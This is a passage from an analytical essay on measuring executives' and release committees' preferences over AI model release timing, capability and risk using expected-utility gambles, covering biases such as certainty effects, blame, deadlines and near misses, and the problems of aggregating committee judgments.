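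An easier test is to ask the trade-off question directly, without probabilities. If utility is linear in capability, the uncorrected weights imply that 47% of the gain today is as good as all of it in 26 weeks, and the fully corrected weights imply 22%. An executive who answers 45% probably doesn't need the average correction, and one who answers 25% probably does.

### Is the corrected answer what the person wants?

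All three remedies assume that the executive has utilities of the kind the axioms describe, and that errors in the answers obscure them. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker accept expected utility as a guide to how people should choose, but not as a description of how they do choose, so they see no conflict in using a descriptive theory to correct the answers before applying expected utility.

Allais would have objected that choosing A and D can be reasonable, because someone who gambles and ends up with nothing has to live with having turned down a guarantee. If an executive would bitterly regret losing six months on a training method they didn't need to try, a correction that ignores this regret misrepresents their preferences. The analyst can try to include the regret in the outcome, treating "26 weeks late after a failed gamble" as different from "26 weeks late". But then the two answers no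 longer determine the two weights, because the gamble's worst outcome is no longer the worst corner of the scale.

More radically, there may be no settled preference to recover. Imai and colleagues describe recent work suggesting that probability weighting comes from the difficulty of thinking about numbers. Oprea (2024) found that people show the same pattern when the task is equally complicated but involves no risk. Oprea and Vieider (2024) found that insensitivity to probabilities disappeared when people who already knew a gamble's odds also saw samples drawn from it. On this view, the executive's 60% partly reflects confusion, and an interviewer may do more good by reducing the confusion than by correcting for it later. The interviewer could, for example, show the executive a hundred simulated attempts at the untested training method before asking the question.

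When there are only a few decision-makers, discussing the correction with them is better than applying a formula. The interviewer can tell the executive that their answers imply giving up 53% of the gain to avoid a 26-week delay, that a typical correction would make it 78%, and ask which is closer to what they would accept. If the executive has a view after thinking about it, the analyst should use that. If not, the analyst should keep both sets of weights and see whether they lead to different release dates.

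### Very small chances of catastrophe

The running example holds harm constant, but someone may want to measure how bad a catastrophe is compared with a delay. The obvious gamble has the executive choose between getting the full gain for certain after six weeks and releasing the same model today, with a small chance that criminals use it to shut down a hospital network. Suppose the executive would accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. If the shutdown has utility 0 and a safe release today has utility 1, the delay lowers utility by 0.0001, so the shutdown is 10,000 times as bad as the delay.

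That figure is unreliable because nobody knows how the executive treats a chance of 1 in 10,000. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Their weighting function fits probabilities between 5% and 95%. Applying it outside that range is guesswork, but it does show how large the correction could be. With the 1992 parameters, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss counts as about 17 in 10,000, and loss aversion more than doubles its effect. After correction, the shutdown is only about 260 times as bad as the delay. An executive who instead rounds the risk down to zero would have accepted 1 in 1,000 just as readily, so their answer contains almost no information about how bad they consider the shutdown.

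People differ widely even when the chances are larger. Eight of the 25 students in the 1992 experiment never took the risky option when its chance of loss was 10% or less and the alternative was a sure loss equal to the risky option's average loss. Two took it 80% of the time.

Chained gambles, like those in the breast-reconstruction study, avoid tiny probabilities by using intermediate outcomes. To avoid the six-week delay, the executive might accept a 10% risk of a 26-week delay with no gain. They might then accept a 10% risk of cancelling the model to avoid the 26-week delay, a 10% risk of a lawsuit that halts all the company's releases for a year to avoid the cancellation, and a 10% risk of the hospital shutdown to avoid the lawsuit. Multiplying the four risks gives 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, the same answer as before, but the executive only had to think about 1-in-10 chances.

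Chaining helps with risks that people can't picture, but it doesn't remove weighting or loss aversion, and the errors multiply along the chain. If loss aversion makes the executive accept only a 5% risk at each of four links when their utilities imply 10%, the product is 16 times too small, and the shutdown looks 160,000 times as bad as the delay instead of 10,000. With the 1992 parameters, the correction to the chained answers is even larger than the correction to the direct one. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite several health studies in which versions of the standard gamble that should have agreed gave systematically different utilities. An interviewer who uses a chain should therefore also ask a question that leaves out one of the intermediate outcomes. If the executive accepts a 10% risk at each of the two links on either side of that outcome, they should accept a 1% risk when it is left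 out.

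## How targets, blame and deadlines change an individual's choices

Certainty effects and distorted probabilities would affect an executive's answers even if nothing were at stake. But executives also have release dates to meet, boards to answer to and jobs to lose. Some of these pressures lead people to violate an axiom. Others don't, but still cause the interviewer to misinterpret the answers, for example because the executive is thinking about losing their job when the question is about delay.

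### Targets

The executive with the launch event in week 8 gambled on the release date only when the certain date would miss the event. A target date in the company's plan can have the same effect. Suppose an executive must choose between a certain 12-week delay and a coin toss between 8 and 16 weeks. If the executive mainly wants to meet the plan, they will gamble when the target is week 10 and choose the certain delay when it is week 14, even though the options are the same.

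In *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior*, Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1980) studied a similar effect with money. They gave 30 students pairs of gambles with equal average payoffs, then raised or lowered every payoff by the same amount. These are the results for one pair.

| Change to every payoff | Gamble A | Gamble B | Students choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
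| Add $30 | 50% $74, 10% $30, 40% −$25 | 30% $40, 50% $30, 20% $15 | 17% |
| None | 50% $44, 10% $0, 40% −$55 | 30% $10, 50% $0, 20% −$15 | 37% |
| Subtract $30 | 50% $14, 10% −$30, 40% −$85 | 30% −$20, 50% −$30, 20% −$45 | 67% |

Gamble B has no chance of a loss when $30 is added and no chance of a gain when $30 is subtracted. Gamble A still offers an even chance of a gain after the subtraction. Ten students thought aloud as they chose, and most noticed early on whether a gamble offered only gains or only losses. There was little sign of a reversal in pairs where the change moved both gambles, or neither, entirely to one side of zero.

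Payne and colleagues then gave four such pairs to 84 managers at European firms, about half of them vice-presidents or above, with payoffs in units of $100,000. The managers chose the riskier gamble 35% of the time when the payoffs were raised and about two-thirds of the time when they were lowered. In 40% of the 336 comparisons, a manager switched from the safer gamble to the riskier one when the payoffs fell, and in 8% a manager switched the other way.

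These reversals are consistent with the independence axiom, because winning $74 and winning $14 are different outcomes and a utility function can be concave above zero and convex below it. The results only rule out a utility function that is concave everywhere, which was the usual assumption in management science at the time. The release example is a bigger problem because the delays stay the same and only the plan changes. If missing the plan has no consequences of its own, no single curve uD can describe both choices.

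Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, measured how much risk managers will take when they are below a target. They first offered each manager a choice between a certain loss, such as $10, and an even chance of losing twice as much or nothing. They then varied the odds until the manager was indifferent. They summarised each manager's answers with a number α, where a shortfall of size s counts as s^α. A manager who is indifferent between a certain shortfall and a probability p of one twice as large has α = log(1/p)/log 2. A value below 1 means the manager seeks risk below the target.

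Of the 224 managers with usable answers, 158 (71%) had an average α below 1, and about half had an average below 0.5. An executive with an α of 0.5 considers a certain four-week overrun of the plan as bad as a 71% chance of an eight-week overrun and a 29% chance of being on time. Such an executive will readily try a shortcut that might delay a late release further.

Managers become more cautious when a loss could ruin their company. Laughhunn and colleagues told 75 of the managers that losing $20 million could bankrupt their company. When that loss was possible, 48 of the 75 avoided risk, compared with 34 when the company could survive every loss. The abstract's figure of 64% switching to avoiding risk includes managers who had avoided it all along. Only about 21 switched to avoiding risk, while about 7 switched to taking it.

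Targets may also affect how delay and capability interact. *Risk Preferences for Gains and Losses in Multiple Objective Decision Making* (Fischer, Kamlet and colleagues, 1986) describes an earlier experiment in which managers were averse to risk over several attributes when the outcomes were gains, but inclined to take it when they were losses. In the release example, the weights add up to more than 1 for someone averse to this kind of risk and to less than 1 for someone inclined to take it. The executive's weights of 0.25 and 0.60 add up to 0.85, but the total might be more than 1 under a less ambitious plan.

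An interviewer can test whether a planned release date affects an answer by repeating the question about delay with a different date. If the answer changes, the interviewer should ask what would happen if the company missed the date. A penalty in a customer's contract is a real cost and belongs in the description of the outcome, but missing a date on an internal slide may have no consequences.

### Attention to the worst case

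*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) concluded that managers do not take risks by weighing an average return against its variability. Part of its evidence came from interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives. According to *What Is Risk to Managers?* (Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg, 2023), 80% of the managers in that study asked about the worst outcome or the maximum loss when they evaluated an uncertain prospect. Only some considered probabilities part of risk, and even they paid more attention to the size of the loss.

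Christoffersen and colleagues tested these ideas on 4,287 managers of small and medium-sized Danish companies. Each manager rated, from 1 to 7, the risk of a hypothetical investment with a worst, a middle and a best case. The returns and probabilities of these cases varied at random. Managers rated the risk higher when the worst case was more likely or more severe, so they did not ignore probabilities. But the researchers found no evidence that the likelihood of the worst case mattered more when the loss was larger, as it would if managers multiplied the two. A risk rating is not a choice, though, and when the same managers rated how attractive the investment was, the middle and best cases affected their answers too.

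An executive who looks only at the worst case will refuse the untested training method until it is almost certain to succeed, whatever the sure alternative is. Both indifference probabilities will then be close to 100%, so the weights will add up to almost 2. If the executive refuses at every probability below 100%, they violate continuity.

The interviewer can check for this by making the worst outcome milder, such as no gain after 13 weeks instead of 26. The executive in the running example should then lower their indifference probability for the full gain after 26 weeks from 60% to about 54%. A much larger drop suggests that the worst outcome is dominating the answer.

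### Blame

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people whether a drug with benefits and side effects should be allowed on the US market. Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable for their decision. If an unsold drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed. These participants also thought about the problem in more complex ways.

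Tetlock and Boettger attribute their result to loss aversion and fear of blame reinforcing each other when a change would harm identifiable people. Judging by this experiment, an accountable executive would be more cautious about releasing a model than about keeping an equally risky one on the market. If the outcomes consist only of benefits and harms, the executive would be ranking the same two lotteries differently depending on whether the model was already on the market. *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* (2024) also reports a preference for existing arrangements, in studies that did not emphasize accountability. In three studies, covering institutional requirements, political candidates and city ordinances, people demanded more justification for a change than for keeping things as they were.

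An interviewer can ask an executive for the highest risk of an incident at which they would release a model, and then for the highest at which they would keep the same model on the market if it were already released. If the answers are 0.2% and 2%, the interviewer should ask why they differ. The executive may have a good reason, such as customers who have come to depend on the released model, but may also be worried about being blamed, since it is easy to blame an incident after a new release on the person who approved it.

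Fear of blame can also make an executive look more patient than they are. Someone who keeps asking for another round of tests appears to mind delay very little, but may just want someone else to make the decision. This is another reason not to infer a trade-off rate from past delays alone.

Accountability does not always make people more cautious. Lerner and Tetlock's (2003) review, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, proposes a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the prediction that people who know their audience's views, and have not yet committed themselves, will agree with the audience because that is easiest. The paper also cites a 1979 role-playing study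 by Fox and Staw, in which business students acted as administrators. Those given an insecure job and a sceptical board committed themselves most strongly to a failing policy.

*Do the Right Thing* tested how accountability affected people in advertising who used market research to make predictions. Accountability led account managers and researchers to give the research more weight, and creative staff to give it less. It also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. At an AI company, the heads of safety and product might likewise react in opposite ways to the same pressure. The safest approach would be to interview them separately, before either has publicly defended a release date, and to keep their individual answers from their superiors.

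### Deadlines

The curve for delay should include a deadline for the release, like the launch event in week 8, but not a deadline for making the decision, which should not change how good any outcome is.

*Tempus fugit* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2013) reports two experiments in which people chose between gambles under time pressure. Time pressure did not change attitudes to risk for gains but made people more averse to risk for losses. When a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, people became both more averse to losses and keener on gains, depending on how the gamble was worded. The researchers suggest that people in a hurry pay more attention to the overall chance of breaking even, which would make targets more influential.

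Later evidence conflicts with the result for losses, so the direction of that effect is unsettled. Kirchler and colleagues (2017) ran experiments with more than 1,700 people in three countries, who had to either answer within seven seconds or wait before answering. Time pressure increased risk-taking for losses and, less reliably, risk aversion for gains. It is also uncertain whether the results apply to a release committee, which may have days to decide rather than seconds.

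Time pressure may also make people less consistent. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) developed a model in which people think less when thinking costs more. The model predicts faster but worse choices. To test it, they charged people for each second spent choosing between two lotteries and used the number of inconsistent choices to measure decision quality. Kirchler and colleagues found that answers contained less random error when people had to wait.

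If time pressure changes preferences, an executive's choices could satisfy every axiom both in a calm interview and on the day of the decision, but imply different utilities. The interviewer can test for this by repeating a few questions with a short time limit. If the quick answers are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the slow ones, the executive is probably just making more mistakes. If they are all higher or all lower, the interviewer should show the executive both sets and ask which they would stand by. Most people would probably choose the slower answers.

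### Near misses

Sometimes a company releases a model with a serious flaw and, by luck, nobody exploits it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations fail to learn from such near-misses because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards.

This mistake can lead an executive to lower a risk estimate that should rise. Suppose an executive thinks the company's misuse filter is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound filter fails on 5% of releases and a faulty one on 50%. If the filter fails, there is a 25% chance that someone causes an incident, so the chance of an incident on the next release is 6.9%. A review then finds that the filter failed on the last release but that nobody exploited the failure. The filter is now probably faulty, and the chance of an incident on the next release rises to 11.5%. An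 executive who notes only that the last release caused no incident will instead lower the estimate to 6.5%.

This mistake concerns beliefs and violates none of the axioms, but it could affect answers even in a standard gamble, where the interviewer states the probabilities. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate, and the feeling can affect a choice even when the odds are known. In a 2011 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described a simulation in which people drove a rover on Mars. Everyone learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain and that such a storm had a 40% chance of destroying the rover's wheels. Of those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, three-quarters drove on, compared with 13% of the others. The earlier storms would be a good reason to doubt the 40%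 figure, but not to accept more risk if it is correct.

Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) examined when a near miss leads to complacency and when to action. Much depends on whether people see the event as a disaster that didn't happen or one that almost did. Before asking about gambles, an interviewer could ask the executive to recall past releases and say how each might have gone wrong. An executive who accepts more risk at the same stated odds after describing a lucky escape is probably relying on a feeling of safety.

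### Refusing to trade

Some executives will refuse to say what chance of a hospital shutdown they would accept in return for an earlier release. Baron and Spranca (1997) used the term *protected values* for values that people refuse to trade off against others, especially against money. People with such values often pay little attention to quantity, so they may consider a small violation just as wrong as a large one.

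Even thinking about such a trade can look bad. In an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues (2000), participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving a million dollars for the hospital. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock and colleagues call the first kind of choice a *taboo trade-off*. An executive may see a question that weighs weeks of delay against hospital shutdowns as a taboo trade-off, and refuse to answer to avoid looking callous.

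Refusals can violate different axioms. An executive who says that an earlier release can't be compared with a lower risk of a shutdown violates completeness. They may sound indifferent, so the interviewer should make one option slightly better, for example by moving its release date a day earlier. Someone who was indifferent will now prefer that option, while someone who can't compare the two will probably still have no preference.

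Another executive may rank all the outcomes but violate continuity by rejecting any gamble that could end in a shutdown. If the interviewer nevertheless records an indifference probability of 100% for a six-week delay, the delay gets the same utility as no delay, even though the executive prefers no delay.

Few people are likely to refuse at every probability. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, strongly criticises AI companies for taking catastrophic risks, but writes that a 10⁻³⁰ probability of GPT-5 ending civilisation would hardly be worth worrying about. Baron and Leshner reported in 2000 that many people who described a value as absolute made exceptions when asked to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was small and unlikely. An interviewer can therefore start with a tiny probability and increase it, though answers about tiny probabilities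 are unreliable for other reasons.

Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. If he is indifferent between continuing and halting at exactly 2%, he has in effect answered a standard gamble in which halting is the sure option and the indifference probability is 98%. Häggström warns against applying the figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly less than half. Anyone asking decision-makers about catastrophic risk must therefore specify whether the probability refers to one release or to a whole programme.

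Protected values may lead an executive to refuse to consider any of the outcomes, even in an interview that holds harm constant. In the running example, every outcome includes a 1% chance of a hospital shutdown. The interviewer can lower that chance to a level the executive already accepts for the current model, but the resulting weights may not apply at 1%.

### Blame as part of the outcome

An outcome is supposed to include everything the decision-maker cares about, including the harm of being dismissed. An executive who takes less risk to avoid blame may have seemed inconsistent so far only because the analyst left that harm out.

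An executive might have to choose between approving a model for release today, with a 2% chance of an incident, and referring the decision to a regulator who will approve the same model today with the same 2% chance. If the only outcomes are "no incident" and "incident", the two options are the same lottery, and an executive who strictly prefers to refer the decision violates the axioms. But if "incident, and I am blamed" is a different outcome from "incident, and the regulator is blamed", the lotteries differ and the preference is consistent with the axioms.

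The new description is useful because it leads to predictions. Suppose no incident has a utility of 1, an incident blamed on the regulator has 0.2, and an incident blamed on the executive has 0. Approving the model at a 2% risk then has an expected utility of 0.98. Referring it at a 2.5% risk has an expected utility of 1 − 0.025 × 0.8, which is also 0.98. The executive should therefore be indifferent between these two options, and also between approving at 4% and referring at 5%. If they aren't, they violate the axioms even with blame included.

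Suppose the executive passes the first test but fails the second, explaining that being blamed feels worse after accepting a 4% risk than after accepting a 2% risk. The analyst could again describe these as different outcomes. If the analyst does this every time, each outcome's description will eventually include the lottery it came from. The independence axiom concerns the same outcomes appearing in different lotteries, so no choice could then violate it. The axiom would also be useless, because the analyst couldn't use the utilities found in one question to predict the answer to the next.

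The philosopher John Broome discussed this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing to climb would be cowardly. His preferences look circular, but they satisfy transitivity if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from just staying at home. Broome observed that if we can always make such distinctions, no set of choices will violate transitivity. He proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

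By this standard, "blamed for the incident" should count as a separate outcome, because the person blamed may lose their job. Missing a plan date counts if it loses the company a contract, but not if someone only mentioned the date in a meeting. The feeling that blame is worse after accepting a 4% risk is harder to classify. It may arise because a board punishes recklessness more severely, in which case the executive has a reason to care.

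Broome's rule requires someone to decide which preferences are rational, because the axioms don't determine this. People who think preferences can't be rationally criticized will not accept the rule. Tetlock and Boettger similarly note that a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework may be reasonable in another. An analyst can use a less demanding rule, which is to add a distinction only if the executive can state it in advance and it correctly predicts their answers to new questions.

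### Whose utility the interview measures

Including blame makes the executive's preferences consistent, but the resulting utilities may differ from the company's. The company loses the same amount from an incident whether or not the executive keeps their job.

In the running example, suppose the weights of 0.25 and 0.60 accurately describe the company's preferences, and the executive shares them. However, the executive expects to be dismissed if they choose the untested training method and it fails. On the same scale, dismissal makes the worst outcome worse by 0.5. To find the indifference probability for the full gain after 26 weeks, we solve

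p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.5) = 0.60, which gives p = 1.1/1.5 ≈ 0.73.

For an immediate release with no gain, the same calculation gives 0.50. An interviewer who doesn't know about the threat of dismissal will record these two numbers as weights.

| | Company's preferences | Answers affected by fear of dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| kD | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| kC | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Immediate gain as good as the full gain after 26 weeks | 47% | 47% |
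| Gain after 26 weeks as good as an immediate release with no gain | 42% | 68% |
| Points of gain given up to avoid the first week, for a model with 20% of the gain | 1.4 | 3.5 |

Both pairs of weights imply that 47% of the gain today is as good as all of it in 26 weeks, so the usual first check will not reveal the problem. But the interaction between delay and capability has changed sign, and the trade-off rate for a weak model has more than doubled. A company that used these weights would release weak models too early. The executive's preferences satisfy every axiom, but the interviewer has mistakenly treated the outcome "late with no gain, and dismissed" as if it were "late with no gain".

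The interviewer can reveal the problem with a direct trade-off question at the other end of the scale, asking what gain after 26 weeks is as good as an immediate release with no gain. The executive will say 42%, because this question involves no gamble and no dismissal, but the recorded weights imply 68%. The interviewer can then repeat the standard gambles in a scenario where the board has chosen the training method and the executive can't be blamed. If the indifference probabilities fall to 25% and 60%, fear of dismissal caused the difference.

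Asking executives to answer for their company doesn't ensure that they adopt its point of view. Laughhunn and colleagues asked some managers to choose as if investing their own money and others their company's. They found no significant difference in α among their five groups. But by their counts, 82% of the managers answering for themselves sought risk below the target, compared with 57% of those answering for their company, a gap that chance doesn't easily explain. The company questions also involved much larger sums, however, so we can't tell whether the managers had adopted the company's point of view.

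Personal rewards can change how people choose among the same lotteries. Schneider, in *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level*, asked 89 people to rank six lotteries under different rules. Under one rule, everyone who averaged at least $80 on three of their preferred lotteries won $2. Under another, only the two people with the largest winnings won prizes. Slightly more than half played safer under the first rule and took more risk under the second, both sensible ways to win a prize. The others did not respond to the rules. So an analyst can't assume that a bonus for an on-time release has affected an executive's answers.

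A person's own preferences can affect an organisation's decisions too. In Bodnaruk and Simonov's *Loss Averse Preferences, Performance, and Career Success of Institutional Investors*, funds whose managers were more averse to losses took less downside risk and earned lower risk-adjusted returns. These managers were also more likely to lose their contracts. The study covers mutual funds rather than AI companies, and the correlation could have other causes, but it suggests that professionals' personal preferences affect the decisions they make at work.

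A company can also try to reduce the conflict. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways to stop people from persisting with losing projects. Among the most effective were making bad outcomes less threatening and judging people by how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. A company that applied this to releases would not dismiss an executive for taking a reasonable risk that went wrong. Until a company makes that change, it should choose release dates using the weights that exclude the threat of dismissal, and use the weights that include it only to predict what the executive will do.

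## How committees, rivals and company rules change the choice

Release decisions usually involve several people. Even if each of them answers the gambles calmly and without fear of blame, the company may not have consistent preferences, because combining individually consistent answers can produce inconsistent ones.

### A majority that runs in a circle

Suppose a committee of three must choose between releasing a model to everyone now, releasing it only to a small group of partners, and waiting six weeks.

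| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product | Release now | Limited release | Wait |
| Head of security | Limited release | Wait | Release now |
| Head of research | Wait | Release now | Limited release |

The head of product wants users to have the model as soon as possible. The head of security wants defenders to have it before attackers do. The head of research would rather finish training, but thinks that if the company releases an unfinished model, it should at least learn from many users.

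If the committee votes on two options at a time, release now beats limited release, limited release beats waiting, and waiting beats release now, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences are intransitive even though each member's are transitive, so no utility function can describe the committee's preferences. If the committee votes between two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

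Kenneth Arrow (1951) and Duncan Black (1958) showed that a group of rational members may fail to act rationally. Kuon, Mathauschek and Sadrieh note in *Teams Take the Better Risks* (1999) that economists often avoid this problem by treating a firm as one person.

Requiring unanimity prevents the circle but violates completeness. The three members don't all agree on how to rank any two options, so the committee can't rank them either. It will probably wait by default, which the head of product considers the worst option.

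Adding up utilities avoids both problems. Suppose interviews give these numbers:

| Member | Release now | Limited release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head of security | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Head of research | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The committee should wait, according to these totals. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi justified adding utilities this way. If the members agree on the probabilities, and the group satisfies the axioms and respects unanimous preferences, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the interviews can't supply the weights, because each person's scale has its own zero and unit, so someone has to judge how much each member's stake should count. If the head of product has twice as much at stake as the others and the company counts those utilities double, releasing now has the highest total, at 2.3.

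### Whether discussion makes groups more consistent

Experiments, mostly with students, give little evidence that committee discussion corrects errors such as the certainty effect. Many of them use the *common-ratio* test. In one version, people choose between a 60% chance of winning 600 and a 90% chance of winning 320, and later between a 10% chance of 600 and a 15% chance of 320. The second choice divides both chances by six, so under the independence axiom people should choose the same prize both times. Many people choose the smaller prize the first time and the larger prize the second.

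Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, gave common-ratio tests to pairs of people. The pairs violated expected utility theory in a pattern very close to that of individuals. With one exception, Bone and colleagues also found no evidence that deciding in a pair made people more consistent in their individual choices.

Kuon and colleagues compared 16 individuals with 16 teams of three at the University of Bonn, in a study published in a journal in 2007. The table shows how many individuals and how many teams had no violations on three tests.

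| Test | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | 4 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Choosing one gamble but setting a higher price on the other | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Same final payoffs, described as gains or as losses | 4 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

Only the difference on the last test was statistically significant, and with 16 teams the experiment could have missed moderate differences on the others. When one gamble had both a higher average payoff and a lower risk than the other, teams chose it 73% of the time and individuals 56%. Kuon and colleagues suggest that a single member could usually stop the team from choosing the worse gamble, because the argument against it was strong.

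Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, ran a larger experiment with 156 students. Most chose alone, then in groups of three, then alone again, while a control group chose alone throughout. In the middle stage, control students showed the usual common-ratio violation 38.7% of the time, compared with 56.2% for groups that decided by majority and 58.9% for groups that had to be unanimous.

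Voting alone can make a committee violate independence. Suppose one member takes the safer gamble in both choices, another takes the riskier gamble in both, and a third takes the safer one first and the riskier one second. The safer gamble wins the first vote and the riskier one wins the second, although two of the three members satisfy independence. Baillon and colleagues calculate that if 30% of people always choose the safer gamble, 30% always choose the riskier one and 40% switch from safer to riskier, 56.8% of randomly chosen groups of three will show the violation. With a different mix of people, voting can make groups more consistent than their members.

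To separate the effect of voting from that of discussion, the researchers calculated how each group would have voted if its members had kept to their earlier individual answers. The real groups committed common-ratio violations about as often as these simulated groups, so discussion had changed little.

Discussion did help when someone could prove that an answer was wrong. In another task, one lottery was better than the other in every respect, but the layout hid this. Majority groups chose the better lottery 63.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% for students in the control group, and most of the improvement remained when members chose alone again. Groups in which nobody made the argument did no better than the control group.

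A release committee will therefore probably catch an arithmetic mistake, but it may not correct a certainty effect, because nobody can prove that a preference for certainty is wrong. This is another reason to interview members separately and discuss any inconsistencies with them individually before combining their answers. People may also support a riskier or safer option in a group than they would choose alone, which Jagau and Offerman call a *choice shift*. An interviewer who meets only the whole committee will not be able to detect this shift.

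### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Unlike participants in these experiments, who knew the odds, members of a release committee have to estimate them. They may agree on a decision while disagreeing about both the facts and the values behind it.

Suppose two committee members must decide whether to release a model now or wait six weeks. The head of product wants to release now if a rival is about to release a similar model, to keep customers, but otherwise would rather wait and improve the model. The head of safety wants to release now only if no rival is about to release one, because two launches at once could start a race of hasty updates. The table shows how much utility each would gain or lose from releasing now instead of waiting, assuming their utility scales are comparable.

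| | If a rival is coming | If no rival is coming | Estimated chance of a rival | Expected gain from releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product | +0.1 | −0.2 | 90% | +0.07 |
| Head of safety | −0.2 | +0.1 | 10% | +0.07 |
| Average of the two | −0.05 | −0.05 | 50% | −0.05 |

The head of product favours release only if the chance of a rival is above two-thirds, and the head of safety only if it is below one-third. Both vote to release because their estimates of that chance differ. If they agreed on any single estimate, at least one of them would change their vote. A company that averages their utilities should wait, because waiting has the higher average utility whether or not a rival is coming.

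The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin named this *spurious unanimity* in 1997, according to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022). It causes trouble for more than simple averages. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered any procedure that meets four conditions:

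1. The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
2. The group's values depend only on its members' values.
3. If all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
4. The group never chooses an option when every member prefers another.

They proved that if the group then maximises expected utility, it must take its beliefs from only one member. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion about groups whose members choose by expected utility using their own probability estimates. Under some technical assumptions, a group that follows expected utility and respects strict unanimous preferences must copy one member. If the group must also prefer any option that at least one member prefers and nobody opposes, no procedure works unless, as Mongin explained in a later article, the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

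In a standard gamble, the interviewer states the probabilities, so all members share them and Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities applies. Asking about beliefs separately therefore matters even more for a committee than for one executive. A later draft of the 2022 paper, *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), defends this separation on principle. It argues that what a group should believe is a question about evidence, that how to combine its members' interests is an ethical question, and that there is no reason for one theorem to answer both.

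The drawback is that the company will sometimes overrule a unanimous committee. That seems acceptable in the example, since at least one of the two members must be badly wrong about the rival. It is harder to defend when no evidence could settle the disagreement, because the chair would then be imposing a belief that no member holds.

The company also needs a way to combine its committee members' beliefs. Suppose one member thinks the chance of an incident is 2% and another thinks it is 20%, for an ordinary average of 11%. A test then gives a result that is four times as likely if an incident is coming as if it isn't. The members get 29% if they revise their own estimates before averaging, but 33% if they average first. The order doesn't matter if they average geometrically, by multiplying their odds together and taking the square root. This gives 6.7% before the test and 22% afterwards.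 Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group that both follows expected utility theory and revises its beliefs consistently must average beliefs geometrically and values in the ordinary way, given continuity and a minimal respect for unanimity.

### Exaggerated answers

A member who knows how the company will combine the answers can move the result toward their own preference by exaggerating. Suppose three members would give up 1, 2 and 3 points of capability gain to avoid a week of delay, and the company uses the average, 2. The most impatient member can claim 6, which raises the average to 3, that member's true answer. If the most patient member responds by claiming 0, the most impatient member can bring the average back to 3 by claiming 7.

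Members can do the same in a standard gamble. Someone who wants to wait can raise their indifference probability for the full gain after 26 weeks from 60% to 90%. If their kD is still 0.25, they will seem willing to give up only 13% of the gain to avoid the wait, when the true figure is 53%. A direct trade-off question may expose this unless the member has worked out the matching answer.

Using the median instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate. In the example, the median stays at 2 however far the impatient member exaggerates. This works for a single number, such as the trade-off rate, but taking the medians of kD and kC separately can produce a pair of weights that no member holds. The median also ignores how strongly people feel.

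Exaggerated beliefs are easier to deter than false reports of how much someone minds waiting, because only the beliefs can be checked against later events. The company can record each member's probability of an incident and score it by its squared distance from what happened, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. A member who believes the chance is 20% gets the best expected score by saying 20%.

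Discussion may also help. Baillon and colleagues cite a theoretical result that juries wrongly convict and wrongly acquit more often under a unanimity rule if jurors vote strategically. In a later experiment by Goeree and Yariv, such differences between voting rules disappeared when jurors could talk before voting.

### When a rival may release first

In the running example, no rival releases a comparable model within 26 weeks. If one might, each week of waiting raises the chance of coming second. An executive who would wait twelve weeks when no rival is close, but not when one is, hasn't violated any axiom. As with blame, the analyst's description of the outcome is incomplete, here because it omits whether a rival's model is already on sale.

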